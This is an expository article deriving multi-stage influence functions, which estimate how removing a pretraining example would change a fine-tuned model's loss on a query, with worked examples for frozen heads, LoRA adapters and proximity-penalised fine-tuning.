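# Tracing a fine-tuned model's behavior to pretraining data with multi-stage influence functions

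## Two training stages and what an influence function measures

A multi-stage influence function estimates how a fine-tuned model's output would differ if one example had been missing from an earlier training stage. Many language and image models are trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns a general task, such as predicting the next word, from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning then continues training from the resulting parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

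In a typical case from *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) pretrained ELMo, a language model, on 30 million sentences, then built a classifier on top of it to judge the sentiment of tweets about a Republican Party debate. Suppose the classifier gets one tweet wrong, and we want to know how its loss on that tweet would change if one particular sentence had been absent from pretraining. The tweet is the query, the test input whose loss we want to explain.

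The obvious way to measure a pretraining sentence's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the sentence, pretraining and fine-tuning again, and comparing the results. Ranking all the sentences this way would take 30 million pretraining runs, each followed by its own fine-tuning run. Chen and colleagues note that pretraining can take days. At one day per run, the total is about 82,000 years of machine time. This is an underestimate, because results also depend on random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore define the quantity of interest as an average over those choices, so each deletion needs several retrainings. Even when there is only one run to repeat, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) motivates influence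 functions by the amount of computation that leave-one-out retraining requires.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment called LIMA, in which 1,000 curated fine-tuning examples brought a 65-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4 in a human study. LIMA's hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly settles style and format. If that is right, the source of a factual error is probably in the pretraining data, which is a reason to search there even though the fine-tuning set is much smaller.

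The idea of using a derivative instead of retraining comes from statistics. In the 1970s and 80s, statisticians used it to find data points with a large effect on a fitted regression, often on tiny datasets (24 points and 10 parameters in one case). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning models trained in one run, and Grosse and colleagues later scaled this version to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues derived the first version for two training runs. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the two-run version to language models of about three billion parameters in which fine-tuning updates the whole network.

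### The derivative for a single run

Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the pretraining examples and $\theta$ the vector of parameters. The loss $\ell_{pt}(z,\theta)$ is a number that grows as the model does worse on $z$. Pretraining looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$L_{pt}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_{pt}(z_i,\theta),\qquad \theta_{pt}=\arg\min_\theta L_{pt}(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_{pt}(z,\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of the loss on $z$ with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H_{pt}=\nabla^2 L_{pt}(\theta_{pt})$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes curvature. A small step away from $\theta_{pt}$ raises the average loss a lot in a direction of high curvature and hardly at all in a flat one.

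Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\theta_{pt}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\big[L_{pt}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_{pt}(z,\theta)\big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L_{pt}(\theta_{pt}(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}(\epsilon))=0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that one can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon=0$. The first term yields $H_{pt}$ times the movement of the parameters. From the second only the gradient of $z$ survives, since everything else still carries a factor $\epsilon$. Solving for the movement gives

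$$\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$, and the inverse Hessian makes the movement larger in directions where the training loss curves less. This derivation relies on the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly with $\epsilon$ as long as the Hessian is invertible. The Hessian is invertible if the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and has positive curvature in every direction at its minimum.

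Removing the example $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, which cancels its term in the average loss. The sum over the other $N-1$ examples is still divided by $N$ rather than $N-1$, but this rescales the loss without moving its minimum. The predicted change in the parameters from removing $z$ is therefore $\frac{1}{N}H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt})$.

A one-parameter example shows the size of the approximation error. Suppose the model fits the mean of $N$ numbers, with loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient is $\theta_{pt}-z$, so the formula gives a shift of $(\theta_{pt}-z)/N$ when $z$ is removed. The true shift is $(\theta_{pt}-z)/(N-1)$, so with 100 numbers the estimate is 1% too small.

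To get from parameters to a query $x_t$, choose a differentiable measurement $m(x_t,\theta)$, usually the query's loss, and apply the chain rule:

$$I(z,x_t)=-\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{pt})^\top H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

With this sign, a positive score means that more weight on $z$ raises the query's loss. Removing $z$ changes the loss by about $-I/N$, which lowers the loss if the score is positive. Koh and Liang and Chen and colleagues use the same sign. Bao and colleagues, and Bae and colleagues (2024), omit the minus sign from their formulas, so a large positive score there means that the example helps.

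### Curvature that cannot be inverted

Neural networks don't meet these assumptions. Their loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues (the curvatures along the matrix's own axes), and its inverse either does not exist or gives a meaningless estimate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls the classical formula ill-defined for such models.

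The usual repair has two parts, both of which Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out. First, the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $H_y$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

$$G=A^\top H_y A.$$

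$G$ includes the curvature of the loss but not the curvature of the network. For any direction $v$, the product $v^\top G v$ equals $(Av)^\top H_y(Av)$, which cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, meets that condition.

$G$ can still be zero in some directions, so the second part is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal so that one inverts $G+\lambda I$. Along a direction with curvature $10^{-6}$, the plain inverse multiplies a gradient by a million, whereas with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ the factor is about 9,900. Damping also changes what the score measures, because it amounts to adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{pt}\|^2$ to the reweighted loss, which pulls the parameters toward the values they already have. With very large $\lambda$, the curvature drops out and the score becomes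 a rescaled product of two gradients.

Koh and Liang tested the patched formula on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. They added damping of 0.01, removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. But they resumed training from the existing parameters each time instead of starting over. Bae and colleagues (in the 2022 paper) split the mismatch with retraining from scratch into five components, three of which dominated: the different starting point, the pull that damping adds, and the original run's lack of convergence. Errors from linearizing and from solving the linear system approximately were much smaller. This evidence suggests that an influence function for a neural network measures a local response, meaning how the trained model would shift if it lost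 the example while staying close to its present state. An accurate estimate of that shift may still differ from the result of retraining from scratch.

More recent evidence on language-model pretraining comes from *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with 68 million to 5.6 billion training tokens. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the linguistic feature or fact in question. A two-stage score includes a one-stage estimate as a factor, so it presumably inherits this imprecision, and fine-tuning may add more.

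### Why the formula does not reach the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning has its own $M$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and its own loss. We write $L_{ft}$ for the average loss, $\theta_{ft}$ for the final parameters and $H_{ft}$ for the Hessian. The single-stage argument can't be applied to the fine-tuning run because the pretraining example $z$ does not appear in $L_{ft}$, so there is no weight on it to perturb. Applying the argument to pretraining gives only the effect of $z$ on $\theta_{pt}$, but the model that produced the error has parameters $\theta_{ft}$.

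Pooling the pretraining and fine-tuning data does not help much. Bae and colleagues (2024) point out that applying the formula to the pooled data means assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets at once, but fine-tuning tends to make a network lose some of its fit to the pretraining data (catastrophic forgetting).

There is a tempting shortcut, which is to evaluate everything at the fine-tuned checkpoint:

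$$I_{\text{short}}(z,x_t)=-\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})^\top H_{ft}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{ft}).$$

Bao and colleagues note that the gradient $\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{ft})$ is at least well defined when the fine-tuned model keeps the output domain of the pretrained one. A language model fine-tuned to follow instructions still assigns probabilities to the next token, so its pretraining loss on $z$ can still be computed. If fine-tuning replaces the output layer with, say, a two-way sentiment classifier, the gradient does not exist, because the model has two outputs and the pretraining loss requires one for each token in the vocabulary.

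By comparison with the single-run derivation, the shortcut, even where it exists, gives exactly the effect of adding $z$, with a small weight, to the *fine-tuning* loss, whereas the original question was about the effect of removing a sentence from pretraining. The two effects may rank examples similarly, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Bao and colleagues use the shortcut as a baseline in their language-model tests.

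In this literature, "stage" can also mean a phase of learning within a single training run. Lee and colleagues study such phases in a toy network that learns to tell animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. Giving "dog" more weight in training helps the network with "sparrow" in the early phase and hurts in the later one. At a larger scale, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) follows 18 variants of Pythia, a family of open language models, through 154 checkpoints each, and finds that the kinds of data with the most influence shift as pretraining goes on. Both studies keep the same training objective throughout, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning have separate losses and datasets, with a known point where one switches to the other. A two-stage influence function treats pretraining as one block, so it cannot show whether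 $z$ mattered early or late in pretraining.

### The chain rule across both runs

What connects the runs is the starting point. Pretraining hands $\theta_{pt}$ to fine-tuning, so a small change in $\theta_{pt}$ may produce a change in $\theta_{ft}$. The initialization Jacobian $J=\partial\theta_{ft}/\partial\theta_{pt}$ collects these sensitivities: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th fine-tuned parameter moves with the $j$-th pretrained one. The multi-stage influence is then

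$$I(z,x_t)=\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})^\top\,J\,\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})^\top\,J\,H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

Reading the formula from right to left, $z$ shifts the pretrained parameters, $J$ maps that shift to a change in the fine-tuned parameters, and the query gradient converts that change into a change in loss. Each gradient is computed on the model for which its loss is defined, so replacing the output layer is no longer a problem.

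The query gradient takes little compute, and finding the effect on $\theta_{pt}$ is the same as the single-stage problem. $J$ is the difficult factor, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle it. $\theta_{pt}$ does not appear in the fine-tuning loss $L_{ft}$. Chen and colleagues observe that if $L_{ft}$ were strongly convex, every starting point would lead to the same solution, so $J$ would be zero and no pretraining example would influence the final model. In deep networks, fine-tuning usually ends near its starting point, so the starting point does matter, but $L_{ft}$ alone does not determine how much.

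The choice of $J$ can change the sign of the score. Suppose a model has two parameters, extra weight on $z$ moves their pretrained values at rates $(1,-2)$, and the query gradient is $(1,1)$. If fine-tuning preserves both shifts in full, $J$ is the identity matrix and the score is $-1$, so $z$ helps. If fine-tuning preserves the first shift but only a fifth of the second, the score is $1-0.4=0.6$, so $z$ counts as harmful.

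To obtain $J$, a method needs an assumption or added expression that makes $\theta_{ft}$ a differentiable function of $\theta_{pt}$. It can assume that fine-tuning freezes the shared parameters, add a penalty on the distance from $\theta_{pt}$, or differentiate through each optimizer step.

Sometimes the query's loss depends on the pretrained parameters directly as well. In the tweet classifier ELMo stays frozen: each tweet first passes through ELMo, and a small new network then reads off the sentiment. If a pretraining sentence disappears, ELMo represents the tweet differently even with the new network held fixed, and the new network also ends up with different weights, because it learned from different representations. With $\theta_{ft}$ standing for the new network's parameters only, the score is a sum over both paths:

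$$I(z,x_t)=\Big[\nabla_{\theta_{ft}}m^\top J+\nabla_{\theta_{pt}}m^\top\Big]\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\epsilon}.$$

One can also count the frozen parameters as part of $\theta_{ft}$. $J$ then contains an identity block for them, which already covers the direct path, so one must drop the second term.

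## When fine-tuning keeps the pretrained parameters frozen

The initialization Jacobian is easiest to obtain when fine-tuning freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new part on top of it. The frozen network still processes every fine-tuning example, so its parameters appear in the fine-tuning loss as constants. Changing these constants slightly would change the best parameters for the new part, and the implicit function theorem gives the rate of change. Chen and colleagues treat this case first. Freezing already links fine-tuning to pretraining, so the loss needs no extra term to connect them.

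The pretrained model has shared layers with parameters $W$, which turn an input into a vector of features, and a head with parameters $U$, which turns those features into the pretraining prediction. Pretraining fits both together, so $\theta_{pt}=(W,U)$. The developer then discards $U$, holds $W$ fixed and trains a new head with parameters $\Theta$ for the new task, so $\theta_{ft}=\Theta$. In one of Chen and colleagues' image tests, $W$ contains the parameters of convolutional layers that were trained together with the pretraining head to tell birds from frogs. The new head uses the features from those layers to classify images of eight other kinds of object.

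### Theorem 1 and its proof

Here $F(W,\Theta)$ denotes the fine-tuning loss $L_{ft}$ as a function of the shared parameters $W$ and the new head's parameters $\Theta$, and subscripts denote derivatives. The gradient with respect to the head is $F_\Theta$, and the Hessian $H_{ft}$ is $F_{\Theta\Theta}$. The matrix $F_{\Theta W}$ contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how fast the head's gradient changes as the shared parameters change.

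Give a pretraining example $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ and let both runs finish at a minimum. Two optimality conditions hold there:

$$\nabla L_{pt}(W_\epsilon,U_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,W_\epsilon,U_\epsilon)=0,\qquad F_\Theta(W_\epsilon,\Theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

The gradients in the first condition are taken with respect to $W$ and $U$ jointly. The second condition has no separate term in $\epsilon$ because $z$ is not a fine-tuning example and can affect $\Theta$ only through $W$.

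Differentiating the first condition at $\epsilon=0$ repeats the single-run argument and gives the movement of $W$ and $U$ jointly. Fine-tuning uses only $W$, so we keep only the entries that belong to it, which the notation $[\cdot]_W$ indicates:

$$\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}=-\big[H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,W,U)\big]_W.$$

Differentiating the second condition gives

$$F_{\Theta W}\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}+F_{\Theta\Theta}\frac{d\Theta}{d\epsilon}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{d\epsilon}=-F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}.$$

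When $W$ changes, the old head no longer minimizes its loss, and the term with $F_{\Theta W}$ is the resulting gradient at the old head. The head has to move until the curvature of the loss in the head's parameters brings that gradient back to zero.

These two rates make up Theorem 1. Chen and colleagues prove it by expanding both optimality conditions to first order around the unperturbed solution, which amounts to the same calculation. (One intermediate line in their printed proof lacks a minus sign on the shift of $W$ and $U$, but the final formulas have it.) The influence on a query then follows from the chain rule:

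$$I(z,x_t)=-\Big(\nabla_W m-F_{W\Theta}F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\nabla_\Theta m\Big)^{\!\top}\big[H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,W,U)\big]_W.$$

Here $F_{W\Theta}$ is the transpose of $F_{\Theta W}$. In the notation of the general formula, the Jacobian $J$ has the block $-F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}$ in the columns for $W$ and zeros in the columns for $U$, because training the new head does not use $U$. The large bracket depends on the query but not on $z$, so one can compute it once per query and reuse it for every pretraining example.

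Since fine-tuning discards $U$, it may seem that $U$ could drop out of the calculation from the start. It can't, because $W$ and $U$ adjust to each other during pretraining. Split the pretraining Hessian into blocks $A$ for $W$ alone, $C$ for $U$ alone and $B$ for the interaction, and split the gradient of $z$ into $g_W$ and $g_U$. The rules for inverting a block matrix give

$$\big[H_{pt}^{-1}g\big]_W=(A-BC^{-1}B^\top)^{-1}\,(g_W-BC^{-1}g_U).$$

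Using $A^{-1}g_W$ instead would give how $W$ would move if $U$ were fixed at its present value. This overstates the curvature, because the loss curves less along $W$ when $U$ can adjust too. It also ignores $z$'s indirect effect on $W$ through $U$. With $A=2$, $B=C=1$ and the gradient $(1,2)$, the joint calculation moves $W$ at rate $+1$, while the calculation with $U$ held fixed gives $-0.5$. Holding $U$ fixed can therefore get the direction wrong even when the Hessian is positive definite, as it is here.

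### The direct and the indirect path

The two terms in the large bracket are the two paths from the tweet classifier: the direct one, through the query's own features, and the indirect one, through the head, which adapts to $W$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\Theta}{dW}=-F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}.$$

The same split arises in other problems where one optimization runs inside another. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) uses it to find how a network's validation loss depends on settings such as the strength of regularization. The settings replace $W$, the trained weights replace $\Theta$, and the formula for the response is identical. The direct term in that problem is often exactly zero, because a regularization setting affects the validation loss only through the weights. With a frozen network, the direct term is usually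 not zero, because the query passes through $W$ before reaching the head.

Statisticians had this algebra well before either application. They call an estimator two-stage, or plug-in, if it maximizes an objective that contains the output of an earlier estimation, as *Inference for Two-Stage Extremum Estimators* (2024) defines it. A general way to analyze such estimators, which *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) traces to Newey and McFadden's work of 1994, is to stack the equations of both steps and treat them as one system. Doing that here gives

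$$\begin{pmatrix}H_{pt}&0\\ [\,F_{\Theta W}\;\;0\,]&F_{\Theta\Theta}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d(W,U)/d\epsilon\\ d\Theta/d\epsilon\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,W,U)\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper right corner is zero because the head is trained after pretraining, so pretraining affects the head but not the other way around. Because of this zero, one can solve the system from the top down, and it has a unique solution only if both $H_{pt}$ and $F_{\Theta\Theta}$ are invertible.

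The econometric problem of generated regressors is an even closer match. In that problem, the inputs to a second regression are predictions from a first. *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors* (2023) separates the effect of the first step into an indirect part, which changes the function that the second step fits, and a direct part, which changes the point at which we evaluate it. These correspond to the two paths above, with the features as the regressors and the head as the function.

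### A worked example

A case with one shared parameter and one head parameter is small enough to retrain exactly. Pretraining fits $W$ to 100 numbers with mean 1, and its loss is the average of $\frac12(W-z_i)^2$. There is no pretraining head, so $W$ is all of $\theta_{pt}$. The minimum is at $W=1$, with Hessian 1. Fine-tuning multiplies $W$ by a head weight $\Theta$ and tries to make the product equal to 2, with a small penalty on the size of the head:

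$$F(W,\Theta)=\tfrac12(\Theta W-2)^2+\tfrac18\Theta^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Theta$ to zero gives $\Theta=2W/(W^2+\tfrac14)$, which is 1.6 at $W=1$. The curvature there is $F_{\Theta\Theta}=W^2+\tfrac14=1.25$, and the mixed derivative is $F_{\Theta W}=2\Theta W-2=1.2$. The head therefore responds to $W$ at rate

$$\frac{d\Theta}{dW}=-\frac{1.2}{1.25}=-0.96.$$

With the head fixed, the prediction $\Theta W$ rises by $\Theta=1.6$ per unit of $W$. But the head shrinks as $W$ rises, which reduces the increase by 0.96, to 0.64 per unit.

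For a query with target 1 and loss $\frac12(\Theta W-1)^2$, the prediction of 1.6 is 0.6 too high, so the loss rises at a rate of 0.6 per unit of prediction and $0.6\times0.64=0.384$ per unit of $W$. For the pretraining point $z=3$, the gradient is $W-z=-2$, and extra weight on the point moves $W$ at rate $+2$. The influence is therefore $0.384\times2=0.768$. Because it is positive, this point raises the query's loss, and the formula predicts that removing it changes the loss by $-0.768/100=-0.00768$.

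Retraining without the point gives almost the same answer. The mean of the remaining 99 numbers is $97/99\approx0.9798$, the best head is about 1.6195, the prediction is about 1.5868, and the loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.17215, a change of $-0.00785$. The estimate is therefore about 2% too small. Roughly half of the gap is the formula's 1% error for any mean of 100 numbers, and the rest comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line in $W$ when it is slightly curved.

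Leaving out a path causes a far larger error. The direct path alone gives an influence of $0.6\times1.6\times2=1.92$, which is 2.5 times the correct value. The indirect path alone gives $-1.152$, which has the wrong sign.

Without the penalty on $\Theta$, no pretraining point would have any influence. The best head would be $\Theta=2/W$, so the prediction would be 2 whatever the value of $W$. At $W=1$, the direct path's contribution of $+2$ and the indirect path's $-2$ would cancel. The direct path alone would give the point $z=3$ an influence of 4 on the same query, although its true influence would be zero.

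Real features behave similarly. If a change in pretraining only applies an invertible linear map to them, such as a rescaling or rotation, a linear head without a penalty can apply the inverse map and make the same predictions as before. Pretraining then affects the fine-tuned model only by changing which predictions a head could make from the features. With a penalty, even a rescaling affects the predictions, because the penalty is larger for some heads than for others. Large changes in $W$ are therefore poor evidence of influence on the fine-tuned model, because the head may undo most of them.

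### Where the premises hold

In the example, both runs reach a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), both Hessians are invertible, and the best head varies smoothly with $W$, all of which Theorem 1 requires.

Stopping early can change the sign of the head's response to $W$. Suppose the head in the example starts at zero and takes two gradient steps of size 0.4, which bring it to 1.2 instead of 1.6. Differentiating through those two steps shows that the head changes with $W$ at a rate of $+0.56$, but the formula gives $-0.32$ at $\Theta=1.2$. The two rates differ because the formula assumes that the head has finished adapting to $W$.

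Some losses have no stationary point. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) notes that in its simplified model of pretraining, the loss has no finite minimizer if the data are linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide the classes without error. Once every example is on the correct side, scaling up the weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. A linear classifier on frozen features has the same problem whenever flat boundaries in the feature space can separate the fine-tuning classes. Adding a penalty such as $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Theta\|^2$ fixes this, because beyond some size, scaling up the weights increases the penalty more than it lowers the loss.

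The penalty also makes the head's Hessian invertible. Without it, a linear head for several classes has directions with no curvature, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The penalty ensures that the curvature is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. The pretraining Hessian has no such guarantee, and for a deep network it needs the damping and the Gauss-Newton substitute that single-stage methods already use.

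A lemma in *Delta-STN* (2020), another paper on tuning hyperparameters, gives sufficient conditions for the solution to vary smoothly. If the loss is twice continuously differentiable near the solution and the Hessian of the inner problem has only positive eigenvalues, then a unique, smoothly varying solution exists in some neighborhood, with the derivative given above. A penalized linear head with a standard loss meets these conditions as long as the features vary smoothly with $W$.

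A head with a hidden layer may not meet these conditions, even with a penalty. For example, a head might multiply $W$ by two weights, $a$ and $b$, to predict $abW$, with target $\frac14$ and penalty $\frac18(a^2+b^2)$. For $W$ below 1, the best choice is $a=b=0$, because any useful prediction adds more penalty than it removes error. Just above 1, there are two equally good heads, $a=b=\pm\frac{\sqrt{W-1}}{2W}$, and the weights grow at an infinite rate as $W$ passes 1. The Hessian is singular at $W=1$, so the formula breaks down there. Elsewhere each solution is smooth and the formula works locally, but a large enough change in $W$ could still take it past 1.

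Not all of the heads Chen and colleagues test have a convex training problem. The head for handwritten digits is a single linear layer, so its problem is convex, but the head in the other image test has a hidden layer of 1,500 units, and the one in the tweet classifier has a hidden layer of 64. The networks use tanh, a smooth activation function, but the shared layers for the digits include max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values and is not differentiable where two values tie for the largest.

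A well-regularized linear head thus makes $J$ about as reliable as it can be. It doesn't improve the other factor, $dW/d\epsilon$, which still has all the problems of single-stage influence in a deep network. This may partly explain why the scores correlate only moderately with retraining in Chen and colleagues' frozen-feature tests (0.62 and 0.47).

### Adapters on a frozen base model

Developers of language models now often freeze the whole network and train small additional matrices called adapters. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, write its objective for a pretrained weight matrix $W$ as

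$$\min_{X,Y}\; f(W+XY^\top),$$

where $f$ is the fine-tuning loss and $X$ and $Y$ are thin matrices with only $r$ columns each. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, they cite a LoRA run that trained 37.7 million.

If we let $\Theta=(X,Y)$, this is a loss $F(W,\Theta)$ with $W$ held fixed, and the proof of Theorem 1 still holds because it doesn't require $\Theta$ to be on top of the network. This extension is an inference from the form of the loss and appears to have no published test. The same reasoning would cover prompt tuning, which freezes the network and learns a few artificial input vectors.

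The adapter case is simpler in one respect, because a language model normally keeps its output layer when it receives adapters. There is then no discarded head $U$, and $W$ is the whole of $\theta_{pt}$. Developers often merge the adapter into the base weights before deployment, which gives the weights $W+XY^\top$. Their Jacobian with respect to $W$ is the identity, from the direct path, plus the derivative of $XY^\top$ with respect to $W$.

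As with a linear head, the adapter's response can cancel the direct path. Suppose a single base weight $w=1$ has target 2, the adapter has two parameters $x$ and $y$, and the loss is $\frac12(w+xy-2)^2+\frac18(x^2+y^2)$. The best adapter has $xy=0.75$, for a merged weight of 1.75. If a change in pretraining lowers $w$ to 0.98, the best adapter has $xy=0.77$ and the merged weight is still 1.75. This adapter can replace the whole base weight. In a large matrix, a low-rank update can compensate for only some of the possible changes, so more of the pretraining influence should survive.

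The penalty in this example has the same form as the one in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, which penalizes the squared entries of both factors and argues that ordinary LoRA training includes such regularization, explicitly or implicitly. For adapters, however, a penalty is not enough to make $F_{\Theta\Theta}$ invertible. *GPart* (2026) points out that many pairs of factors produce the same update, because replacing $X$ by $XG$ and $Y^\top$ by $G^{-1}Y^\top$ leaves the update unchanged for any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $G$. If the factors have full rank, these replacements give 64 directions per adapted matrix at rank 8 along which the loss is flat. The penalty fixes the relative scale of the factors but not their rotation, so 28 of these flat directions remain.

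These flat directions need not distort the score, because moving along them changes neither the merged weights nor the query's loss. A very small amount of damping makes the system solvable and hardly affects the result. A larger amount is riskier when there is no penalty, because damping treats a unit of change in $X$ and a unit of change in $Y$ alike. Doubling $X$ and halving $Y$ leaves the model the same but changes how much a unit of change in each affects the merged weights, so two identical models could receive different scores.

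Part of the required calculation has already been done. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) scores fine-tuning examples by computing single-stage influence for a language model of about a billion parameters, using only its roughly 1.2 million LoRA weights and a damped Hessian. Tracing a query back to pretraining would require the same kind of inverse Hessian for the adapter, plus the mixed derivatives $F_{\Theta W}$ and the inverse of the pretraining Hessian for the entire base model. Inverting the pretraining Hessian is by far the largest of these calculations, so the adapter's small size saves little of the total work.

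## Linking the stages with a penalty on distance from the pretrained parameters

When fine-tuning updates the whole network, the pretrained parameters only set the starting point and are no longer constants in the fine-tuning loss. Training can remove the effect of the starting point. If the fine-tuning loss is strongly convex (its curvature is at least some fixed positive number in every direction), a long enough run reaches the same minimum from anywhere, so $J$ and the influence of every pretraining example are zero.

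Chen and colleagues respond to this convexity obstacle by noting that fine-tuning a deep network usually ends in a local minimum near $\theta_{pt}$. That explains how two very different starting points can lead to different models, but it doesn't make the derivative $J$ nonzero. If the nearby minimum has positive curvature in every direction, fine-tuning from a slightly shifted starting point normally leads back to the same minimum, and $J$ is still zero. A small change in $\theta_{pt}$ affects the fine-tuned model if training stops early, or if the minimum is a flat valley rather than a single point. Both are plausible in practice. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that fine-tuning converges to a strict minimum, because the model is probably overparametrized, meaning it has more parameters than the fine-tuning data can determine.

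Chen and colleagues model neither early stopping nor the valley. They replace the actual fine-tuning run with an optimization problem whose solution depends on $\theta_{pt}$ explicitly:

$$\theta_{ft}=\arg\min_\theta\Big[L_{ft}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{pt}\|^2\Big].$$

The added term is a proximity penalty, the squared distance from the pretrained parameters scaled by a constant $\alpha>0$. Chen and colleagues penalize only the layers that both tasks share, because their fine-tuned model has a new head. Bao and colleagues apply the penalty to all the weights they analyze in a language model. They call the addition post hoc because the developer fine-tunes the model without the penalty, which enters only when someone computes the scores. They justify it by arguing that fine-tuning should preserve the model's general abilities, so its parameters presumably stay close to their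 pretrained values.

### Deriving the Jacobian

At the minimum of the penalized loss, the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_{ft})+\alpha(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{pt})=0.$$

Since $\theta_{pt}$ now appears in the optimality condition, the implicit function theorem applies. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_{pt}$, and remembering that $\theta_{ft}$ moves with it, gives

$$H_{ft}J+\alpha(J-I)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J=\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}.$$

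The multi-stage influence is then

$$I(z,x_t)=-\alpha\,\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})^\top(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

The derivation needs $H_{ft}+\alpha I$ to be positive definite, which holds as long as every eigenvalue of $H_{ft}$ is greater than $-\alpha$. Flat directions are therefore not a problem in the fine-tuning stage, but the penalty does not correct for them in the pretraining Hessian.

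The formula is easy to check by retraining in a one-parameter case. As in the frozen-feature example, let $\theta_{pt}$ be the mean of 100 numbers, and let that mean be 1. Extra weight on the point $z=3$ then moves $\theta_{pt}$ at rate $+2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be $0.2(\theta-2)^2$, with curvature 0.4, and let $\alpha=0.1$. The penalized minimum is at $\theta_{ft}=1.8$, and $J=0.1/0.5=0.2$. For a query with loss $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$, the gradient is 0.8, so the score is $0.8\times0.2\times2=0.32$. The formula predicts that removing the point changes the query's loss by $-0.0032$, and the exact change after retraining both stages is about $-0.00322$.

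If we fine-tune the same model to convergence without the penalty, it ends at $\theta_{ft}=2$ whatever the pretraining data were, so removing the point does not change the result. But if we insert $\theta_{ft}=2$ into the formula and keep $\alpha=0.1$, we get a score of 0.4 and a predicted change of $-0.004$, entirely because the formula includes a penalty that we did not use in training.

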